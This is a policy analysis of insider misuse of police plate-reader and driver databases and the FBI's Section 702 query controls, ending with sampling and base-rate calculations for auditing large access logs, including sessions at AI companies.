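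Other officers searched out of curiosity. A Miami-Dade sergeant looked up LeBron James, Dwayne Johnson and dozens of other celebrities, politicians and fellow officers, and told investigators it was "just a lapse in judgment", according to a list of cases that the Associated Press (2016) published with its investigation. *Police investigation into misuse of database* (2024), from New Zealand's Independent Police Conduct Authority, describes a more extreme case, in which an officer ran more than 38,500 searches in 21 months, or about 60 a day, including around 7,000 while off duty. Some of these searches may have been legitimate, but investigators found that he would scroll through the database for long periods as if it were social media, looking at neighbours, colleagues and gang members he had no reason to investigate. He continued after the police told him he was under investigation. He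 said personal problems had made him lose control, but he could not explain the searches for gang members.

Fewer of the documented cases involve money. A Michigan State Police dispatcher sold personal information to attorneys from the late 1990s until 2008. A retired New York sergeant received probation for selling criminal records to a private investigator.

Some officers used the databases to retaliate. Donna Watts, a Florida state trooper, stopped a Miami officer for speeding in 2011. She later accused more than 88 officers from 25 agencies of looking up her driver record, and said in lawsuits that she had received prank calls and threats. Two Miami-Dade officers ran checks on a journalist after he broadcast unflattering stories about their department.

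In many cases the officer was doing someone a favour. San Jose fired an officer who had used his personal phone to find a car on Flock for his cousin, a domestic violence suspect. The cousin then tracked down the woman who had accused him, as Putman (2026) reported in *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect*. A Hall County deputy ran ten searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. Background checks on officers offer little protection in such cases because they don't cover the person who wants the information.

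An officer doing someone a favour can also believe that it is police work. Ryan Silcocks, a deputy in Alameda County, California, got a call from a family lawyer late one Sunday in 2012. He believed that a woman in a custody case was being assaulted, so he drove to the courthouse while off duty and searched for an address to give to the local police. Internal investigators accused him of three improper searches over five weeks and of passing some of the results to the lawyer, and the sheriff's office fired him. He maintained that he was doing what an officer should do. If he had needed someone else's approval, a supervisor could have sent the call to the officers on duty.

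Searches on romantic partners probably make up a larger share of the known cases than of all misuse. An officer who stalks someone often lets her know that he is watching, and she may complain. A quiet sale of data tends to stay hidden, as does a quiet sale of classified documents.

### How the misuse came to light

Every search leaves a log entry, but in most known cases something else first exposed the officer. The Institute for Justice found that only a few of the dozens of plate-reader stalking cases it analysed began with an internal investigation. Most began when a victim went to the police, usually to report stalking more generally. Colleagues and reporters exposed others. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes a Florida officer who searched for his ex-girlfriend and her parents more than 100 times, so often that a fellow officer noticed.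 In Kentucky, software flagged an officer's searches, as Morales reported for CNN in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*.

| How it came to light | Example |
|---|---|
| The target complained | Jacksonville, Florida: an officer searched for his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend |
| The target found the searches online | Milwaukee: an officer allegedly made nearly 180 searches for a woman he was dating and her ex |
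| A colleague noticed | Orange City, Florida: an officer searched for his ex-girlfriend and her parents |
| Reporters saw a pattern in public logs | Pinellas County, Florida: a deputy allegedly made 300 searches for a woman he wanted to date |
| An internal audit | Little Rock, Arkansas: an officer searched for his ex-girlfriend 28 times in ten days |
| Automated monitoring | Shively, Kentucky: an officer allegedly made 2,048 searches for the mother of his child |
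| Another investigation | Phoenix: a suspect told an undercover drug detective about her source in the police |

The Milwaukee targets used HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects search logs obtained through public records requests. The site gives people whose plates were searched a chance to find out, which most people in a police database never have. Outsiders have even less chance of discovering misuse through a company's internal logs, because they cannot request them, and the victim of an attack that an employee planned with an AI model would not know where to look.

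Internal audits catch misuse when departments carry them out. In Mooresville, North Carolina, an audit found that an officer had used plate readers 31 times for personal purposes, including to track her boyfriend's ex-wife. Investigators alleged that she denied it when questioned, according to FOX LA's *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026). After the Watts case, Miami-Dade police began quarterly audits in which they can ask randomly chosen officers to explain their searches. Accusations can also be mistaken. In August 2026, an investigation cleared an Arizona officer of misusing plate readers, according to ABC15's *Surprise officer cleared of misusing license plate readers* (2026).

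The choice of reviewer matters as well. The woman the Braselton chief was tracking saw no point in going to his department, and asked, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it himself. In the New Zealand case, the country's police authority thought the official deciding the case had a conflict of interest because they worked with a close member of the officer's family, but the police disagreed.

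Most of the plate-reader cases involve dozens, hundreds or thousands of searches, so almost any regular review could have found them. People who searched once or twice and told no one are largely missing from the lists. Reviewers who read only a sample of a log will probably miss them.

### *Van Buren* and the penalties that remain

One of the cases involving payment reached the US Supreme Court. In an FBI sting, a local man offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Cumming, Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate and find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. Van Buren used his own login to search for the plate number, which the FBI had made up. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

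The act makes it a crime to break into a computer, and also to "exceed authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". The dispute was largely about the word "so". The government read it as covering the circumstances, which would mean that Van Buren was entitled to the record for police work but not for a bribe. His lawyers argued that it referred only to obtaining information through the computer access he had. On their reading, he had not exceeded his access, whatever his reason, because he could properly open the record with his login.

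In June 2021 the court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person who is authorised to obtain information only for specific purposes does not violate the act by obtaining it for others. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the law does not cover people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them" (quoted in Mann, *Justices narrow federal computer-fraud statute*, 2021). The law does cover someone who enters files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalise employees who broke an office rule by reading the news on a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

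Under what the court called a "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can enter a given part of the system or can't. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains that the court did not decide whether the gate has to be a technical barrier or can also be a written policy. The test gives compartments a legal use as well as a practical one. An employee who gets into a folder her organisation has closed to her may have committed a federal crime, but if she is allowed to open the folder and uses it for a task the organisation has ruled out, she probably hasn't, at least under this act.

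Other laws still apply. An officer who sells information can be charged with bribery or fraud, and one who uses it to follow someone can be charged with stalking. A federal privacy law restricts the use of driver records and lets people sue over their misuse. At least eight states have made misuse of licence plate readers a crime, according to The Washington Post. Sentences vary widely. The Kansas lieutenant received 18 months of probation. A former California deputy who had used Flock in a months-long campaign against his ex-fiancée received six years in prison for stalking and other offences.

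A sheriff in Idaho used a license-plate reader system to search for his wife's car several times a day, and said he was checking that the system was reliable. The state's attorney general brought no charges, saying that he could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and that Idaho did not treat plate-reader misuse as a crime in itself. The sheriff resigned more than two years before his term was due to end.

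Employers don't have to meet the criminal standard of proof. They can withdraw access, suspend or fire someone, and in policing the state can also revoke an officer's certification. But they still need evidence that a search was improper, and so does anyone who sues. Deb Roschen, a former county commissioner in Minnesota, alleged that officials had looked her and her family up for years in retaliation for her questions about spending. An appeals court rejected her suit because she had not shown that the searches were not permitted.

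### What officers type in the "reason" field

A recorded reason for each search ought to supply that evidence. Flock's search page has a box for the reason, but what officers type there is often useless. In the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described an audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. Officers gave only "investigation" as the reason for about 14.5 per cent of them, or more than 1.6 million, and typed only dots for another 22,743. One officer in the city of Waukesha made nearly 400 searches with a single full stop as the reason. His department retrained him after the newspaper asked about it.

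Police in Norfolk, Virginia, entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed.

Most searches logged with vague reasons may well have been proper. On 1 July 2025, the day a Virginia law requiring reasons for searches took effect, a driver in Norfolk hit an officer with his car and fled. Police ran nearly 900 searches for his license plate. For *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026), WHRO examined the reasons they gave, which included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen", "NPD" and "123". A reviewer who treated "123" as a sign of misuse would have accused an officer hunting for a real suspect. Reviewers can't tell whether an officer is honest from a reason like "inv", because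 any officer can type it.

Haste and poor training explain some of this. A police intelligence centre in the Houston area also told some officers to be "as vague as permissible" because outsiders could obtain the logs through records requests, as 404 Media reported in *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'*. An AI company could create the same incentive if it let too many employees read the log, since a researcher on a secret project would not want to describe the project there.

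A detailed reason can be false. The Kentucky officer in the Shively case said his searches were for a drug investigation, but officials said the woman was not part of one and had no history that would suggest it. The software flagged his activity on a Monday, and he was in custody by Tuesday. Giving a reason did not stop him from making 2,048 searches, but his reason was specific enough that it became evidence against him once somebody checked it, unlike an entry such as "inv".

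A truthful reason also doesn't prevent a search if nobody reads it before the search runs. In Texas, an official searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", according to logs that the EFF obtained. The first of two searches covered 1,295 camera networks. Whether or not the purpose was lawful, the reason was clear enough that a supervisor could have questioned it beforehand.

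In a letter, *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell, a company executive, said that since December 2025 Flock had required officers to choose a type of offence from a menu for every search. The menu prevents entries such as "la la la la", but a dishonest officer can choose a false offence as easily as type one. A case number is harder to fake because it refers to a file that someone else can open. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said that requiring one would "make lying harder and detection easier", at least in a department that cared enough to check.

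Few officers were supplying case numbers. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that less than 3 per cent of the local searches in the logs were linked to a criminal case. Flock had let departments choose to require case numbers since July 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the requirement would become mandatory by the end of the year. Officers will be able to skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag those searches for an administrator to review.

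Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, warned that strict limits could discourage officers from using plate readers. He was especially worried about requiring a judge's warrant, because officers often need a car's location quickly. Typing a case number takes only seconds, but an officer chasing a car that has just left a robbery may not have one yet. An officer can also enter the case number of a real burglary to look up his ex-wife's car. To catch him, a reviewer has to check the burglary file for any connection to her car. For some searches of intercepted communications, the FBI goes further and requires agents to write down the facts that justify the search.

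## Written justification and prior approval at the FBI

The FBI can search some Americans' private messages without a warrant because intelligence agencies collected those messages while spying on foreigners. Until 2019, FBI staff did not have to write down why they were searching for an American. In 2018, a court found that they had made many unjustified searches. Over the next six years, the FBI introduced written reasons, prior approval and penalties, often because an earlier measure had proved too weak. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, covers these changes and their results up to April 2025.

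### What makes a search proper

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad by compelling American communications companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally works in secret, reviews the rules for the whole programme every year rather than approving each target. The government may not target Americans, but it does collect the emails they exchange with foreign targets.

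The FBI receives material only on targets relevant to one of its full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3.67 per cent of the total in 2024. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched this material in the year to April 2025. They search by name, email address, phone number or other term. If the term is likely to identify an American, the search is a US-person query and stricter rules apply. A "US person" can be a citizen, a permanent resident or a company incorporated in the United States (The American Prospect, 2026).

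With a few exceptions, every search must meet three requirements. It must be intended to find foreign intelligence. The person running it must have specific facts indicating that it is reasonably likely to find some. It must also be narrow enough to avoid returning other information unnecessarily.

Suppose an agent learns that foreign hackers have sent a malicious email to an engineer at an American power company. She searches for the engineer's address in the files on that hacking group, to find out what else the hackers sent him. Her search meets all three parts of the standard because its purpose is to gather foreign intelligence, the malicious email makes a result likely, and limiting the search to one set of files keeps out unrelated messages. She would fail the second part if her only reason for searching were that the engineer was coming to the FBI's office for a meeting, and the third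 if she searched every file for his surname, Smith.

The standard requires facts, not just a case number, so a reviewer can disagree with the agent's reasoning as well as check whether the case is real.

### A menu of reasons, 2019

The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews the FBI's searches and must report violations to the court. It found no significant problems in the first few years. From about 2016 it found more and more improper searches, and it attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Some staff were vetting whole groups of people for damaging information, with one justification for everybody. A tool for "batch jobs" let staff run many search terms at once, so a single bad decision could produce many improper searches.

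In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It also criticised the FBI's records. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required staff to write down why a US-person query was likely to return foreign intelligence. The FBI did not, which made its searches harder to review. Outside advisers to the court proposed requiring FBI staff to write a reason before they could see the results. The court liked the idea because it would help reviewers and make staff think about whether a query met the standard.

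In 2019, the FBI changed its systems to prompt users to say whether each search term identified an American. If so, the systems hid any Section 702 content until the user gave a reason. But users could choose the reason from a drop-down menu of common situations, such as the person being the subject of an investigation or having been in contact with a target.

The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021, reviewers found that staff had run searches, without enough facts to justify them, on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu counted as a written statement of facts. A user who chose "in contact with a target" did not have to explain who the target was or how the FBI knew about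 the contact. Flock's menu of offences for licence plate searches, introduced four years later, has the same weakness.

### Defaults, batches and free text, 2021

Many of the improper searches were accidents. FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the system included Section 702 material unless they excluded it. The FBI had designed it that way so that nobody would miss a threat, but some users did not realise they were searching intercepted messages. In June and August 2021, on orders from the Justice Department's leadership, the FBI changed two of its systems so that users had to opt in to searching Section 702 material, and it added a reminder for those who might have forgotten to.

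The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches, to keep one mistake from affecting thousands of people. Reviewers had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. In September 2023 the FBI extended the rule to batches of every size. Reviewers check every batch, and since then they have found only two searches in them that failed the standard. Staff also ran far fewer approved batches, 27 in the year to May 2025 compared with 170 in the year to February 2023.

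In the autumn of 2021, the FBI replaced the menu of reasons with an empty text box. Users had to type the specific facts that justified a US-person query before they could open its results. The court's criticism of the menu had prompted this reform more directly than the others.

EFF (2023) objected to this gradual approach and accused the court of giving the FBI "all-but-endless do-overs" despite years of violations. The court did keep approving the programme while criticising how the FBI used it, so the FBI could expect another chance each time a reform fell short.

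### The deputy director's approval, 2022

Reviewers had also found improper searches involving a member of Congress and several government employees. In March 2022, again on the Justice Department's instructions, the FBI began requiring special approval for sensitive searches. Its deputy director and a senior FBI lawyer both had to approve searches related to public officials, political candidates, political organisations or the news media. Searches related to religious organisations or their prominent members needed only a lawyer's approval.

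Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he considered whether each search was necessary as well as legal. He refused several requests, either because of how the search would look or because he thought the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. Abbate also sent some requests back for changes, such as a narrower search.

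These refusals are the clearest evidence in the review that an approver sometimes stopped a search, but nobody can examine them because the FBI records only the requests that the deputy director approves. The inspector general recommended recording every request. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, since only approved requests lead to searches. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI's objection is weak because without records of the refusals, an outsider cannot distinguish a careful approver from one who approves everything.

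Some requests waited weeks or months for approval. Several witnesses complained about the delays, although some of them also thought that searches this sensitive deserved the time.

### Earlier reasons and escalating penalties, 2023

The text box appeared after a search had run, and reviewers found several cases in which staff had used workarounds to read the results without filling it in. In September 2023 the FBI moved the box earlier, so that a US-person query would not run until the user had entered a reason.

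Members of Congress had been asking what happened to employees who broke the rules. In June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties. Its lawyers investigate each improper search and hear the employee's explanation, and a senior official then decides whether the employee was negligent.

After a first finding of negligence, employees lose access to the material until they have repeated their training and had individual counselling from an FBI lawyer. After a second within 24 months, they must also observe a Justice Department review, and a lawyer must approve all their searches for two weeks to a year. After a third, the FBI suspends their access again while a senior official reviews their whole record and decides whether to restore access. Suspected intentional or reckless misconduct goes to the division that handles internal discipline. Since July 2024, people who approve improper searches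 can face penalties too.

The FBI decided more than 800 cases under these rules between June 2023 and November 2024, and found negligence in six. In five of the six, the employee had not applied the standard thoughtfully, for example by running a kind of search that the training materials described as a likely violation. All six employees lost their access and had to retrain, and none had a second finding against them.

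Staff still worried about the penalties. Several witnesses had heard colleagues call them "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Employees may have feared the investigation more than its likely outcome, because it could leave them waiting for months. The FBI could suspend their access in the meantime, though it sometimes waived the suspension for obvious slips such as typing errors. By March 2026 the FBI may have become stricter. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, states that anyone involved in an improper search immediately loses access pending a review.

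Senior staff and FBI lawyers tried to reassure employees that an honest mistake would not ruin them. The FBI was also developing a tool called the Query Assistant to rate the risk of a proposed search before anyone ran it.

### A lawyer for every American, 2024

The court and the reviewers agreed that the FBI was improving, but the reviewers still found several thousand improper searches in 2022 and 2023. Some staff misunderstood which searches counted as sensitive and ran them without approval. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote most of the FBI's own reforms into law. It added a rule that a supervisor or lawyer must approve every US-person query in advance. Staff can skip this step if they reasonably believe the search could help prevent death or serious injury.

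The FBI applied the rule on the day the act became law, and allowed only lawyers to approve searches. An agent who wants to search for an American fills in a form and sends it to a lawyer, usually in the same field office. If the lawyer agrees, the agent marks the term as American in the search system, types the justification, and enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval. The form is separate from the search system, so the system depends on the agent to enter these details truthfully. Reviewers later compare them with the form.

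The act also banned searches intended only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions, and required the Justice Department to review every US-person query within 180 days. This requirement was due to end by April 2026, but the department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division continue the reviews.

Most witnesses thought the ordinary approvals worked well and did not take long. At least one medium-sized field office had already gone further, and since June 2023 had required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers could handle the work and that agents liked having "top cover" and a record of their reasons.

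### Fewer errors

In 2021, about 9.4 per cent of the searches that the National Security Division reviewed failed the three-part standard. The share fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and to less than 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 act. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the division reviewed only some US-person queries in the earlier years and all of them in the year after the act.

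In that last year the FBI ran about 9,089 US-person queries, counting repeats. The division found that 127 broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the three-part standard, and 59 met it but broke a procedural rule.

| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| The user mistyped the search term | 37 |
| The search was broader than the approved one | 13 |
| The user had too little factual basis | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
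| No deputy director's approval for a media-related search | 7 |
| No adequate written reason in an emergency | 3 |

A search with a typing error fails the standard because the agent has no facts about whoever the mistyped name or number belongs to. Only 18 searches, about one in 500, lacked a sufficient factual basis for some other reason. Nearly half of the searches without a lawyer's approval happened in the first two months of the new rule.

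In most of the searches that failed the standard, a lawyer had approved the search, but the agent then misspelled an approved term or forgot an approved limit. A system that copied the approved terms and limits from the form into the search would have prevented most of these mistakes. Several witnesses wanted the FBI to combine the form and the search, but the main search system, which they described as "ancient" and "brittle", is too old for this. The FBI plans to replace the system but has not set a firm date.

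The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure each reform's effect, because the FBI had introduced so many in a few years. Between June and November 2021, the FBI changed the default, restricted batches, replaced the menu with free text and issued new guidance with the Justice Department. Any of these could explain the improvement in 2022. The FBI also made most of the changes everywhere at once, so no offices remained under the old rules for comparison. The field office with stricter rules might have provided another comparison, but the review reports only its staff's opinions and gives no error rate.

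Of the individual reforms, the change of default has the best evidence behind it. The number of US-person queries dropped immediately afterwards, and the court saw no other apparent explanation. The inspector general concluded that the change also had a "major impact" on improper searches, because it eliminated most of the accidental ones. Under the new default, people only had to decide whether they wanted to search intercepted messages, without explaining their purpose.

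The change also makes the other reforms harder to judge. It removed a large number of unintended searches, many of them improper, so the error rate would have fallen even if people who searched on purpose had been no more careful than before. The main support for written reasons is the reviewers' opinion, which the inspector general shared, that writing a reason makes people think about the standard. The written reasons also gave reviewers something to assess. The evidence for lawyers' approval is somewhat better, because improper searches in batch jobs almost disappeared, although staff were also running far fewer batches.

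### Fewer searches

The number of US-person queries fell much further than the error rate. The years up to 2024 in this table run from December to November.

| Year | US-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figure for 2021 is unusually high because the FBI ran very large batches that year in a single investigation into foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure. The number still fell by more than 99 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

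Some of this was good for privacy. The FBI had stopped searching Americans' messages by accident and vetting thousands of people on a single justification. In April 2024 the court called the decline in searches "striking" and thought this alone showed that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy.

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried, however, that agents had stopped running searches they should run, and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and the fear of penalties. Some witnesses said agents had concluded that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Many searches return nothing, which makes the effort harder to justify.

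The evidence for this is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewees who run searches told the inspector general that they were reluctant to do so, though some had heard colleagues say they were. Agents might not want to tell an inspector that fear of inspections was keeping them from their work. The FBI, the National Security Division and the inspector general had not analysed the causes of the decline.

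Improper searches probably don't account for most of the decline after 2022. Only about 3 per cent of the searches reviewed that year failed the standard, yet by 2024 total US-person queries had fallen by another 95 per cent. Unless the reviewers missed a great deal, most of the searches that disappeared would have been lawful under the rules of the time, though not necessarily useful. Some were probably routine checks that agents ran because they were easy, and others may have become impossible in September 2023, when the FBI removed the intercepted material from one of its search systems.

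To find out how much useful work the FBI lost, someone would have to run the searches that agents chose not to make in a set of investigations, under proper authority, and see what turned up. Until then, the decline in searches could mean less abuse, missed intelligence, or both.

### Ways around the rules

All the extra protections for Americans depend on the user marking the search term as American. If the user marks it as foreign, the system does not prompt for a reason or a lawyer's approval, and the search is not among those that reviewers check in full. In 2021, reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90 per cent of which treated an American as a foreigner. Many of these came from large batches.

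At least one employee, the sixth whom the FBI found negligent, marked an American as foreign to read the search results without writing a reason. The search met the three-part standard, so the employee could have given a truthful justification. The FBI treated the case as negligence, even though the employee entered the false label deliberately to get past a control. Moving the text box to an earlier step did not prevent this, because searches marked as foreign still don't require a written reason. Reviewers now find such labels by checking samples of the searches marked as foreign.

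Another employee marked several searches related to media organisations as not sensitive and ran them without approval. The FBI referred the case to its disciplinary division to find out whether this was deliberate. It was the only such referral between the start of the penalties in June 2023 and the end of the review period in April 2025.

A feature of the search system let users evade the rules in a different way, perhaps without noticing. After a search, they could open an "advanced filter" that listed the people in contact with a surveillance target, choose one and read that person's communications. Choosing an American from the list had much the same effect as searching for them by name. But the FBI had not classed the filter as a search, so users did not have to give a reason or get approval, and the system did not record what they had done.

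The National Security Division learned of the problem around August 2024. Its lawyers do not have access to the search system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during reviews and training visits. The division notified the court and concluded that each use of this filter was a separate search. In early 2025 it told the FBI to switch the filter off. Later that year, the FBI changed the filter so that the system would record each use and prompt users with the usual questions, then turned it back on.

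The division thought that most of these searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the three-part standard, because the filter only narrowed a search that the user had already made. The division could not check this because there were no records. The filter could also have let users look up journalists or politicians without approval, although the division found no sign that anyone had.

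Most of the known errors, before and after the reforms, seem to have been honest mistakes. Staff misunderstood the standard, searched a database they had not meant to include, or misspelled a name. Clearer rules, a safer default and a second reader are good remedies for these, and the FBI's experience is reasonable evidence that they work in combination.

The review's error rate of below 1 per cent is much weaker evidence about an agent who is prepared to lie to look up a former partner. He could mark her as foreign, or invent a connection between her and a real target. The lawyer who approves the search depends largely on the facts the agent supplies, and a reviewer could read the same story months later and count the search as proper. The error rate therefore includes only the abuse that reviewers recognised. The single referral for suspected misconduct could mean that deliberate abuse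 is rare, or that reviewers can seldom recognise it from the written record. Having to put a lie in writing and show it to a lawyer may still deter some people, but the review did not measure that.

### The lapse of the law and an unpublished ruling

Official figures for 2025 show 7,413 US-person queries, 34 per cent more than the year before. *Section 702 by the Numbers* puts the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 per cent, compared with 98.6 per cent in the inspector general's review.

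Prosecutors have to give defendants any evidence that might help them, and the FBI sometimes searches intercepted messages for it. These searches grew much faster than other categories. The American Prospect reported a rise from 113 in 2024 to 1,083 in 2025, which is about half of the overall increase if the total includes them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the programme, said that either the FBI had become far more diligent about defendants' rights or it was misusing this type of search, and she thought misuse more likely. Misuse would be difficult to hide, since Justice Department lawyers check such searches in advance, but the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

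Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, celebrated the lapse on behalf of the EFF. The surveillance has continued because in March the court had renewed its approval of the programme until 17 March 2027. The court reviews the FBI's search rules in the same annual process, so they should also remain in force.

The government has not published the ruling in which the court gave that approval. The New York Times revealed part of the ruling on 9 April, using talking points that the administration had sent to members of Congress. The court had objected to the filter tools that agencies use to sort intercepted messages, and ordered the agencies to rebuild them to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises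 an October report by WIRED, the tools let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. The FBI's earlier filter had a very similar problem, but the public accounts do not make clear whether the rebuilt version of that filter is one of the tools the court rejected.

The law requires the government to publish significant rulings of this court within 180 days. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that this deadline passed on 13 September. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by 6 November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of hiding its own misconduct.

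The government has given only a partial answer. In July, Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, replied "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would release the ruling by the deadline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said before his confirmation that officials were working hard to declassify it. Senator Alex Padilla says the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling that limit the filters. VPNLab.io reported that the White House, the Justice Department and Clayton's office did not respond to WIRED's questions. On 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued Clayton's office for a copy.

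Goitein argues that the official counts are too low because they leave out searches made with such tools. If she is right, the compliance rate leaves them out too, because reviewers examine every query that the FBI records and labels as a US-person query but never see unrecorded searches.

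## What reviewing a sample of the logs can catch

In the year after the 2024 act, Justice Department lawyers were able to read every search the FBI had labelled as being for an American, because there were only about 9,000. The University of Michigan's hospital system logged over 4 million accesses to patient records in a single week. An organisation with a log that large has to choose which entries to read, and a short calculation shows how much that choice affects what reviewers catch.

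### The odds of finding one

Suppose an insider makes k improper accesses, and reviewers read a random share f of the log. Each improper access has a probability f of landing in the sample. If it does, the reviewer recognises it as improper with probability s, the reviewer sensitivity. The chance of catching any one access is therefore f × s, and the chance of missing it is 1 − fs. If each access is caught or missed independently of the others, the chance of missing all k is (1 − fs)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is:

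1 − (1 − fs)ᵏ

Suppose a company logs 100,000 sessions in a month, 10 of them improper, and its reviewers read 0.5 per cent of the sessions, or 500, chosen at random. Even if they recognise every improper session they read, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent.

Suppose the company can identify 2,000 sessions as high-risk, for example because they involved a model without safeguards, and that 8 of the 10 improper sessions are among them. If the reviewers sample all 500 sessions from this group, they read a quarter of it, and the chance of including at least one improper session rises to 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent.

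| Sessions reviewed | Chance of catching at least one if s = 1 | If s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of all 100,000 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 of all 100,000 | 40% | 22% |
| 500 of the 2,000 high-risk sessions | 90% | 66% |
| All 2,000 high-risk sessions | 100% | 99.6% |

Choosing the right group of sessions to review helps far more than hiring ten times as many reviewers. But nobody will read the two improper sessions outside that group.

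Reading faster may not help, because only the product of f and s matters. A team that reads 500 sessions and recognises half of the improper ones does as well as a team that reads 250 and recognises all of them.

Sampling is much better at catching repeated misuse than a single act. The Georgia police chief who searched for the cars of a former girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times would have had about a 95 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of one search in 200. An officer who looked up his ex-wife twice would have had a 1 per cent chance. Someone who needs only one working exploit from an AI model is more like the second officer, and a sample would probably miss them.

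Finding no misuse in a sample is also weak evidence that none occurred. If reviewers read 500 random sessions and find no misuse, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 600 of the 100,000 sessions were improper. This assumes they recognise misuse every time they see it. If they recognise only half of it, the limit rises to about 1,200.

The formula overstates the chance of catching an insider, because a reviewer's mistakes are often not independent. Suppose half of all dishonest insiders are careless and reviewers always recognise their misuse, and the other half write cover stories that reviewers always believe. Average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the chance of catching a given insider in the high-risk group falls from 66 to 45 per cent, because reading more of a good liar's sessions doesn't help.

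### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Software can screen every session, which removes the sampling problem, but most of its alerts may be false when improper sessions are rare. Suppose a screen flags 90 per cent of improper sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper ones. Among the same 100,000 sessions, it would flag 9 of the 10 improper ones and about 1,000 of the 99,990 proper ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

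This is the base-rate problem. When misuse is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more alerts than the misuse does. Cutting that rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would remove about 900 false alarms, while raising the screen's sensitivity from 90 per cent to 100 per cent would add one real alert.

The alerts are still useful because a flagged session has about a one in 112 chance of being improper, compared with one in 10,000 for a random session. If each session takes ten minutes to read, one reviewer could read all the flagged ones in about a month, whereas reading all 100,000 sessions would take about eight years. But if the reviewer mistakes just 2 per cent of the innocent alerts for misuse, about 20 innocent sessions will lead to an accusation, compared with at most 9 improper ones.

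### What the Justice Department reads in full

The Justice Department's National Security Division reads all the searches in the groups it considers riskiest and samples the rest. It reads the searches labelled as being for Americans, every batch job, every sensitive search, and every search made only to find evidence of a crime. The department's Office of the Inspector General reported the results for the year to April 2025.

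| Searches | Number reviewed | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled American, all | 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) |
| Labelled foreign, random sample from across the FBI | 498 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Labelled foreign, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) |

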